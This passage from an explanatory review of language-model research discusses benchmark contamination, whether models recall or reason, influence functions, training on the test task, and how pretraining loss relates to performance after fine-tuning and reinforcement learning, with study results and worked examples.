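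The true shares are probably higher, since the full collections contain far more documents than the samples. A search for exact runs of words also misses paraphrases. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that even reworded test questions in the training data can affect scores. A developer who removes one benchmark from the training text may also leave some of its questions in another benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports about 100 identical question pairs between GSM8K and ToolQA, and about 80 between the competition problems in MATH and the mathematics part of MMLU.

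Comparing a model's scores on questions that do and don't resemble its training text doesn't show how much recall contributed. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) found that models generally did better on common-sense questions that closely resembled their training text, but acknowledged that those questions might have been easier. A question about an everyday situation is more likely both to resemble something on the web and to be easy.

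### Text that was never public

A developer can mostly avoid mistaking recall for reasoning by measuring the loss on text that has never left the company. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in February 2025. In a recorded conversation, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which Alan D. Thompson dates to 11 April 2025, members of the team said that tests designed for people are of little use for judging a model that may have trained on the entire internet. The main alternative, they said, is to measure how well the model compresses held-out text. But if that text is too similar to the training text, a change that only improves memorisation will also make the model look more intelligent. The best held-out text they had found was OpenAI's internal code, which they knew was not on the internet.

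Using private code prevents a model from reciting the files, but the model can still recall the public libraries, common conventions and public snippets that programmers at any company use. A model that remembers more function names will therefore also predict private code better. The loss is still an average over mostly routine tokens. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because publishing the code would make it useless for this purpose.

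### New problems and altered ones

Researchers without private text can write new problems or change old ones so that a remembered answer is wrong. In 2024, a team at Scale AI created GSM1k by having people write roughly 1,000 new word problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models scored clearly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Also in 2024, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark.

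A lower score on new problems is evidence of recall only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and adding an irrelevant remark tests the model's ability to ignore it as well as its memory. Small gaps can also arise by chance. If a model solves about 80 per cent of both GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and a thousand new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so a gap of less than three points is weak evidence of recall.

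In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used templates to test two newer model families, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The developers of both families have released their training data and checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues wrote 200 versions of each of three trick questions from a well-known psychological test, changing the objects and numbers.

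In one of the questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. If the total is T and the difference is d, the right answer is (T − d)/2 and the tempting one is T − d. A model that had only memorised "5 cents" would fail on other numbers. The smaller OLMo 3 model mostly preferred the tempting answer throughout pretraining, both on this question and on one about spreading lily pads. The larger model switched between the tempting and the right answer from checkpoint to checkpoint.

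A model that solved all 200 versions would have a procedure that works on new numbers. But it might have learned that procedure from the many published explanations of this puzzle, and be unable to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

Researchers can also leave the test unchanged and look for the training text that a model's answers depend on. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer and counted how often both occurred in the same document in the Pile. Dividing this count by the frequency of the question phrase gives a crude prediction of the answer. For example, if a question phrase occurs 1,000 times and the answer phrase accompanies it 50 times, the predicted probability is 5 per cent.

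They then computed the rank correlation between these predictions and the probabilities from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. A high correlation means that a model is more confident in answers that the training text often links with the question.

| Test | Correlation with the counts | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.35 at its strongest | stronger |
| MMLU, subjects based on knowledge | above 0.25 at its strongest | weaker |
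| Translation | not significant | not significant |
| GSM8K | not significant | not significant |

The trivia results fit the idea that models answer factual questions from memory. The mathematics results are much weaker evidence of reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A model that mostly fails has little successful reasoning to trace, and its probabilities could be unrelated to the counts for many reasons. Wang and colleagues also found no significant correlation for OLMo models, but the 7-billion-parameter model solved only about 3 per cent of the problems.

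They also changed the instructions given to the models. On trivia, instructions that resembled the training text worked better than unusual ones. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, answered 28.7 per cent of questions correctly with familiar wording and 23.2 per cent with unusual wording. On GSM8K, the unusual wording did better, but the largest gap was 1.6 points (7.9 against 6.3 per cent), about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent.

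Some correlation with frequency is expected even when a test doesn't measure knowledge. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple quantities explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in the probabilities models give to words: the word's frequency, the frequency of short word sequences, and similarity in meaning to the context. A model could therefore predict most text well with little reasoning, which is another reason to test the exceptions separately.

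Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents affected particular answers. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Since that would require millions of training runs, they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average loss and determines how far the parameters move. Multiplying by ∇f converts this movement into a change in f, and an influence of 1 corresponds to a rise of one nat. The researchers divided each score by the answer's total loss to compare answers of different lengths.

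They asked two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations, which the models could usually solve. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

| Answer found among the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
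|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

Missing answers in the training sample can't fully explain the low figures for mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found worked steps in less influential documents in the sample. The same documents tended to influence different mathematics questions of the same kind, such as two questions about the slopes of different lines, whereas factual questions mostly depended on separate documents. For slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included an explanation of the calculation or code for it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one.

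These results suggest that the models learned procedures from worked examples and applied them to new numbers. However, the 5 million documents contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training text, so more influential documents with the exact answers could lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. The method also leaves out the attention layers, which help look up earlier text. The experiment can't show how a model solves hard problems, because the questions were already easy for it.

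A training experiment provides more direct evidence that procedures can transfer. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models first on abstract, structured data and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Starting with the abstract data improved the later pretraining, even though that data contains no facts about the world for a model to recall.

### Giving every model the same preparation

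A model can also do well on a test because it has practised that type of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination. The model may not have seen the test itself, but its developer might have included thousands of multiple-choice questions in the pretraining text, or chosen the text by its effect on benchmark scores.

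They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and question-answer data to their pretraining text. To compare models trained with equal amounts of computation, they fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + g × N

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the level (on the log scale) at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so g is the average advantage of a newer model.

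Next, they trained every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. In a second experiment, they compared copies of only the older models with and without such training.

| Comparison | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
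| Older models with practice against the same models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Both groups after further equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Practice therefore produced gaps about as large as those between older and newer models. Equal practice removed these gaps, leaving no statistically significant differences.

Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU didn't come from memorising its questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, older and newer models did about equally well when each option was scored separately, but the newer models were well ahead when the prompt listed the options, as MMLU does. Remembering MMLU's answers wouldn't help with another benchmark's questions, but practice at choosing among listed options would. This also fits Bhagia and colleagues' finding that scores jumped on every task at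 once when their models learned to answer by letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models enough practice material, abilities became visible in much smaller models, and the apparent thresholds gradually disappeared.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 solved problems three times can teach a model both mathematics and the style of the test. If the newer models had already learned more mathematics in pretraining, the extra training could have let the older ones catch up, hiding a real difference. Someone who uses a model to solve word problems also benefits from its training on them, however the model got it. Still, the experiment does show that a better score at the same level of computation doesn't necessarily mean the model learned more from general text.

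### Does the wording of the training text matter?

Even without copies of the test or deliberate practice, some training text is more like a test than other text. Kim and colleagues measured this similarity with word frequencies alone:

U = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is word w's share of the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of the training text. When U is one bit lower, the benchmark's words are twice as common in the training text, on a geometric average.

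The team trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on different collections of web text, using the same training method. On each of ten benchmarks, models scored higher when they had trained on a collection with a lower U. At the largest size, ranking three collections from lowest to highest U matched their ranking from highest to lowest score on all eight benchmarks the team plotted. A random ranking would match one time in six on each benchmark. The eight results aren't independent, though, because several of the tests use similar words.

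Collections differ in much more than vocabulary, so the team also selected documents within a single collection. They ranked them by how much each one raised or lowered U for seven tests of science and common sense, then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on different shares of the ranking, using 70 billion tokens for each model.

In FineWeb-Edu, the best 20 per cent of documents had a U of 10.93 bits, compared with 11.32 for the whole collection. This means the tests' words were about 31 per cent more common in the selected documents. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose from 59.1 to 61.9 per cent. On four other tests, it rose only from 42.6 to 43.4 per cent, a smaller gain than the variation between training runs. In a second collection, DCLM, accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points per bit.

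Contamination accounts for little of this effect. When the team removed DCLM documents that shared a 13-word sequence with the tests and repeated the selection and training, the gain fell from 4.13 points to 3.40.

A developer can therefore raise particular scores by changing the mix of words, with little effect on other tests. But similar vocabulary doesn't show that a model recalled its answers. A page that often mentions chlorophyll and sunlight probably explains photosynthesis too, and a model could use that explanation to work out an answer. The measure also ignores word order, and it failed to rank the collections on an arithmetic test, a grammar test and a test in other languages. Performance on these tests presumably depends on something word counts don't measure.

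### Prompts with a tempting wrong answer

Wen and colleagues designed prompts in which an easy pattern leads to one answer and solving the problem leads to another. Besides the trick questions, they used five kinds of prompt, each beginning with a series of examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Final question | Easy answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | a favourable review | positive | negative |
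| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | whether a day on Mercury is longer than its year | false | true |
| 90 to 102 ordinary facts about an unnamed historical person | the name of the person's doctor | none fixed | the doctor's name |

In all but the last kind, they compared the probabilities of the easy answer and the intended answer, so a model couldn't fail just by writing its answer in the wrong format.

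On the sums with successive answers, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81 per cent after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The test had 494 questions, so the standard error at 81 per cent is below two points, far too small to explain the change. Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including word problems and general knowledge, stayed stable throughout pretraining. Similar jumps occurred on the other kinds of prompt and in the Apertus models, although Apertus has far fewer published checkpoints. Larger models chose the intended answer more often, but their scores also jumped, usually on harder questions.

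A score of zero means that on every question the next number in the series had a higher probability than the right answer, which can happen even if the model hasn't forgotten how to subtract. Because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, a modest change in the probabilities can bring the score down to zero. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the difference between the two probabilities, and the jumps remained. This shows that the probabilities really had changed, though the accuracy figures can exaggerate the size of the change.

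Such a change would barely affect the pretraining loss if it involved only a few tokens, as with the decisive steps in hard problems. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* had already found that the loss on individual pieces of text can suddenly rise or fall while the average falls smoothly.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the jumps were a side effect of the training procedure, which can make a model's parameters swing. They trained checkpoints for one more step, even at a very high learning rate, and the probabilities hardly changed. They also averaged the parameters of five successive checkpoints, which reduced the jumps but didn't remove them. These tests are stronger evidence against an effect of single steps than against slower swings, because neighbouring checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart and a step covers only a tiny part of that. A better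 test would be to take several checkpoints from an unstable period, continue training each one while gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, as developers do at the end of training, and see whether the results still differ.

Too little training is an unlikely cause, because the models were trained on 9 to 90 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for their size.

Wen and colleagues prefer the explanation that mechanisms for copying easy patterns compete with mechanisms for solving the problem for a model's limited capacity. On this account, recent training text affects which kind dominates. They tested the role of the text by continuing to train one checkpoint on different selections of data. Random text led to more jumps on the successive sums. Text from periods when the score had risen kept the model solving the sums, and text from periods when the score had fallen kept the model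 following the pattern. This supports a role for the training data, but the team ran the experiment on only one test and describes it as preliminary.

Wen and colleagues didn't identify the competing mechanisms inside the network. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they called the two kinds of behaviour distinct algorithms with distinct circuits. The abstract of the September version drops that claim and says only that the data "may" decide which circuits win. They also tested whether several measures of how simple a network's internal solution is could predict which checkpoints would solve the problems. Even with the best layer chosen for each measure, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, and random numbers reached 0.4 under the same procedure.

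The jumps between copying and reasoning, which the authors call "mode-hopping", don't happen on every kind of prompt at once. On the prompts with swapped labels, scores for two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on reviews were almost unrelated to scores on sorting texts by topic. Only scores on paraphrases of the same reviews reliably rose and fell together. A good result on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence about another, even at the same checkpoint.

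Some of the scores are also based on very few questions. At neighbouring checkpoints, the largest OLMo 3 model's accuracy on indirect questions about Hitler swung between 20 and 95 per cent, although it could name him about 90 per cent of the time. The test had five questions about each person, and the researchers asked each question 200 times. If the model went from always getting one question wrong to always getting it right, its score would change by at least 20 points.

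*Grokking in LLM Pretraining* describes a more orderly process in mixture-of-experts models, where different groups of data move from memorisation to generalisation at different times. The two accounts differ on whether a model that has begun to generalise can return to memorising. Both could be right about the cases they cover, because they are based on different models and tests.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tested whether their prompts could identify checkpoints that learn better from further training. They chose a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of the prompts and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly, then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. When given the start of a harmful answer after general training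 with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted continuing it 53 per cent of the time and the later one 21 per cent.

The GPQA gap could partly be chance. A gap of 6.5 points is about two standard errors on the full set of 448 questions, and less than one and a half on the commonly used subset of 198. Longer pretraining might also have made the later checkpoint harder to train. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a small OLMo model did over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks after instruction training if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. That was 30 per cent more pretraining, whereas the checkpoints here differ by only 9 per cent, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

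The team also tried several other checkpoints, including the final one, and the one at 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best. Still, one good choice doesn't establish that the prompts can reliably identify good checkpoints. No other group appears to have published a replication or critique as of early October 2026. A stronger test would use the prompts to rank many checkpoints, then train all of them further and compare the results.

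## Does a lower pretraining loss still help after further training?

Few people use a model straight from pretraining. Developers first train it further to follow instructions, write working code or reason through problems, so its performance after that training matters most. More pretraining doesn't guarantee a better result. When Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same further training, the one pretrained on 4.5 trillion tokens did better than the one pretrained on 4.9 trillion.

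### Two kinds of further training

Fine-tuning on examples continues next-token training on a smaller set of questions with good answers, usually counting only the loss on the answers. Because the examples supply the answers, a model can learn from ones it would almost never have written itself.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works without model solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one. In a common method called GRPO, each answer gets a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the answer's tokens according to

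A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. This makes A +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

The pretrained model must therefore get a problem right some of the time. If it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one right answer. With a success rate of 1 per cent, only 15 per cent of groups do, and with a rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent do. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had this problem with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1 per cent of their training problems and often produced repetitive text early in training. They had to fine-tune it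 on 10,000 correct solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning.

A tiny change in average loss can decide whether reinforcement learning works on a problem. In the earlier four-step example, average loss fell by 0.0025 nats while the chance of a full solution rose from 6 in a million to 13.5 per cent. The chance that a group of 16 attempts would contain a right answer therefore rose from about 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10.

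### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a theory of what further training needs from a pretrained model. They compare the probability of an answer under the model with its probability in the training text. For a number N, they define

Cov_N = the share of answers for which P_text/P_model is at least N

where the answers are drawn at random from the distribution of the text. A low value is good, because it means that the model makes few answers drastically too unlikely.

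They prove that, up to constant factors, this share determines the error rate of best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. If the checker recognises every right answer, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N.

Average loss and coverage both summarise the model's extra loss on each answer compared with a perfect predictor, which is ln(P_text/P_model). The average loss depends on the mean of this extra loss, and Cov_N is the share of answers on which it is at least ln N.

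Suppose that every question has exactly one acceptable answer. Model A has a loss of 5 nats on every answer. Model B has a loss of 0 on half of the answers and 10 on the rest, so both models average 5 nats. Their chances of producing the right answer at least once are:

| Samples per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 16 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 49% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 52% |

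Model A gives each right answer a probability of e^−5, or 1 in 148, so a thousand attempts almost always include it. On its bad half, model B gives the right answer a probability of e^−10, or 1 in 22,000, so a thousand attempts rarely include it. At N = 1,000, Cov_N is zero for model A and 50 per cent for model B.

Model B is the better choice for someone who wants one answer per question, but model A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning with groups of 16 answers. On every question, about a tenth of model A's groups contain a right answer. Model B learns almost nothing, because the answers in each group are all right on half of the questions and nearly always all wrong on the other half.

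A low loss does put a limit on how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ K/(ln N − 1)

where K is the average extra loss on a whole answer. With K = 5 and N = 1,000, the limit is 85 per cent, far above the true values of 0 and 50 per cent. To guarantee a Cov_N of at most 10 per cent, N would have to be about 10^22. The guarantee also weakens as answers get longer, since the extra loss adds up over their tokens.

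Next-token training often achieves much better coverage than this limit suggests. Suppose one response is right in one case out of a thousand and the training set has 100 examples. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the response never appears in the training set, in which case the model that fits the examples best gives it a probability of zero. That model's average loss on new cases is infinite, but it covers the other 99.9 per cent of them. Chen and colleagues' main theorem generalises this example. For the model that best fits the training data, it bounds Cov_N by a quantity that shrinks as the data grows and does not depend explicitly on answer length.

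They also trained models on a graph reasoning task. The extra loss kept falling during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

The true probabilities of ordinary text are unknown, so nobody can calculate a model's coverage of it exactly. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints instead. A developer compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is the lowest. On the graph task, this procedure chose better checkpoints for pass@N than picking the lowest loss did.

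The theory assumes that the pretraining text contains good answers to the task reasonably often. The main theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the text's probabilities exactly. The proofs cover best-of-N sampling, and Chen and colleagues say the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning remain unclear. Reinforcement learning may need less coverage than best-of-N, because what a model learns from one problem can help it with another. Cov_N can also be too pessimistic because it compares whole answers, and a model may reach the right number by a different derivation from the one in the text.

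### Chess as a test case

To find out how well loss predicts the final result, researchers need to put many pretrained models through the same further training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made this practical by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move took four tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of only 81.

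Next, they fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written-out reasoning, which gave possible continuations of the game in chess notation, followed by the best line of play. During reinforcement learning, a model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of a puzzle's solution. They ran this last stage on only four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, each at several points in pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

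For each run, they fitted a straight line to the score:

pass@1 = R + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. R is the score at C₀, and B is the slope, the gain in score from a tenfold increase in C.

Pretraining loss predicted R well on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, with a rank correlation of −0.93 when C₀ was 10^16 operations and −0.99 when it was 10^20. It predicted the scores before reinforcement learning less accurately. But R comes from a fitted line, so it is extrapolated for any run that used less computation than C₀.

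The slope B rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so going from 1 to 10 billion tokens added about as much to the slope as going from 10 to 100 billion would. The correlation was 0.84, which leaves about 30 per cent of the variation in slopes unexplained. Larger models also improved slightly faster than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens. On easy puzzles, the strongest models approached the maximum score, which flattened their slopes and weakened the pattern.

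Shen and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best pass@1. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget increased.

Pass@16, by contrast, hardly changed with reinforcement learning in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining was often a better use of computation. The changes in the models' move probabilities suggest why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reliable on problems it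 could already solve without helping it solve many new ones in 16 attempts.

Chess is a favourable case for using average loss to predict performance after further training, because every token in the pretraining data is about chess, whereas few tokens in web text matter for any one ability. All the models also learned from the same kind of games. Still, the loss measured how well the models predicted human players' moves, while the final task was to find the best move.

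As a check outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Again, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. But all 14 came from one run, in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose. Anything else that changed steadily during training would have predicted the scores too, so this test can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more training data.

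### When a higher loss gives a better result

The chess models had different losses because they differed in size and amount of pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) instead varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the decay multiplies each parameter by 0.9999 per step.

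They pretrained models from two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with different amounts of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, including six that required written-out reasoning. The table compares the setting that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average result on the reasoning tasks:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best result after fine-tuning |
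|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The clearest conflict was in the OLMo-2 model with the longer training. Its loss was 2.6088 nats with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, the versions trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the one trained with 0.1, which had the lowest loss.

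A difference of 0.098 nats is large. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, which describes a different text collection, a 1-billion-parameter model's loss would be that much higher if it trained on about 42 billion tokens instead of 140 billion. Yet the version with the higher loss learned the reasoning tasks better.

Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why models trained with stronger weight decay did better after fine-tuning. A simple linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from these models' internal representations. They may need to learn less during fine-tuning because the useful information is already easy to reach. They also overfitted their training text less, and their attention layers had a simpler structure. The experiments don't establish which of these differences caused the better results, but they fit Liu and colleagues' earlier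 finding that models with nearly equal loss can have representations of different quality.

Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, but each group contained at most ten models, too few to measure the relationship precisely. Han and colleagues also caution that for very large models, or models trained for very long, a much lower loss may help more than stronger weight decay. They tested only fine-tuning on examples, so we don't know whether the same settings would be best before reinforcement learning.

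The two studies are compatible. When developers lower the loss with a larger model or more text and keep the rest of the recipe fixed, they can reasonably expect better results after further training, at least over the range the chess study covered. They have less reason to expect this when they choose among training settings by small differences in loss. Even adding more text can eventually make those results worse, as Springer and colleagues found for a small OLMo model, though no such reversal appeared in the chess study.

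### Which tokens does reinforcement learning change?

Reinforcement learning seems to get most of its gains from a small share of tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues, whose fine-tuning of Llama came up earlier, measured how uncertain a model was at each position with the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on which token is correct. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats when it is split evenly between two.

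Of the more than one million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B generated in mathematical reasoning, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which begin a new step or change the direction of an argument, while those with the lowest mostly completed words, formulas or pieces of code.

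The team then ran reinforcement learning in two ways. One version updated the model using every token of its answers, and the other used only the 20 per cent with the highest entropy. The averages over six mathematics tests were:

| Model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the smallest model on only the other 80 per cent of tokens worked much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncertain tokens account for nearly all of the gains, and suggest that these tokens let the model explore different solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote answers about 24 per cent longer when it learned only from uncertain tokens, so some of its advantage may come from longer reasoning.

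*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, tested the importance of individual tokens more directly. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, named SimpleRL and DAPO after their training methods. The next-token probabilities had barely changed at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and 83 per cent for DAPO.

The team then let the original model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wherever its probabilities differed strongly from those of the trained version, the trained version chose the next token instead. Choices that differed from the original model's own made up only a small part of each answer:

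| Test and trained version | Tokens replaced | Original model alone | With replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |

These replacements were enough to match the trained versions. Conversely, when the original model chose about 5 per cent of the tokens in SimpleRL's solutions to the 2024 problems, accuracy fell from 25.5 per cent to about that model's own level. Many of the swapped words looked equally reasonable to a human reader but led to different continuations.

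DAPO changed some of the original model's confident predictions as well as uncertain ones, so entropy alone doesn't identify every important token. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) selects tokens by how distinctive their probability distributions are, and reports substantial gains from updating only the top 10 per cent.

Most of the replacements were options to which the original model already gave a high probability. At the positions with large changes, the trained version's top option was among the original model's top three over 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. This fits the coverage theory, in which further training makes good answers common once pretraining has made them possible. But the trained version chose the option at each replacement, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model could have produced the solutions by itself in a reasonable number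 of attempts.

Like the decisive steps in the four-step example, such tokens are rare in general pretraining text, so the average loss barely reflects whether a model ranks the right option first or third. Reinforcement learning can fairly easily move the right option from third to first, but it has much fewer correct samples to learn from if the model almost never picks that option.

### What have developers disclosed?

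OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (February 2025) describes unsupervised learning and reasoning as "two complementary paradigms" for improving models. In this account, scaling up unsupervised learning, which for these models mainly means pretraining, improves a model's knowledge of the world and its intuition. Scaling up reasoning teaches a model to write a chain of thought before it answers, which helps with complex science and logic problems. GPT-4.5 is an example of the first approach, and o1 and o3-mini are examples of the second.

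Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Big Technology at the time that a model can't learn reasoning from scratch because "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of." He expected the two approaches to strengthen each other and said GPT-5 could combine them. According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, he attributed the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's focus on reasoning.

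The experiments support Chen's main point. Llama-3.1-8B needed fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could work properly, and chess models with little pretraining gained little from reinforcement learning. The chess results also suggest that pretraining contributes more than knowledge, since chess puzzles require hardly any facts about the world.

If pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other, there is no single correct way to divide a model's progress between them. Suppose a model with little pretraining scores 10 per cent before reinforcement learning and 20 per cent after it, while one with more pretraining scores 15 and 40 per cent. If we count the extra pretraining first, it accounts for 5 of the 30 points gained between 10 and 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning accounts for 25. If we count reinforcement learning first, it accounts for 10 points and the extra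 pretraining for 20.

Estimating this interaction for a large commercial model would require several pretraining checkpoints, their losses on the same text, and their scores before and after the same further training. OpenAI has not released the parameters or intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4.5 or its later flagship models, so outsiders can't run the experiment on them. OpenAI's statements from early 2025 also don't show how much each stage contributed to its 2026 models. Outsiders can study the question with the open checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus.
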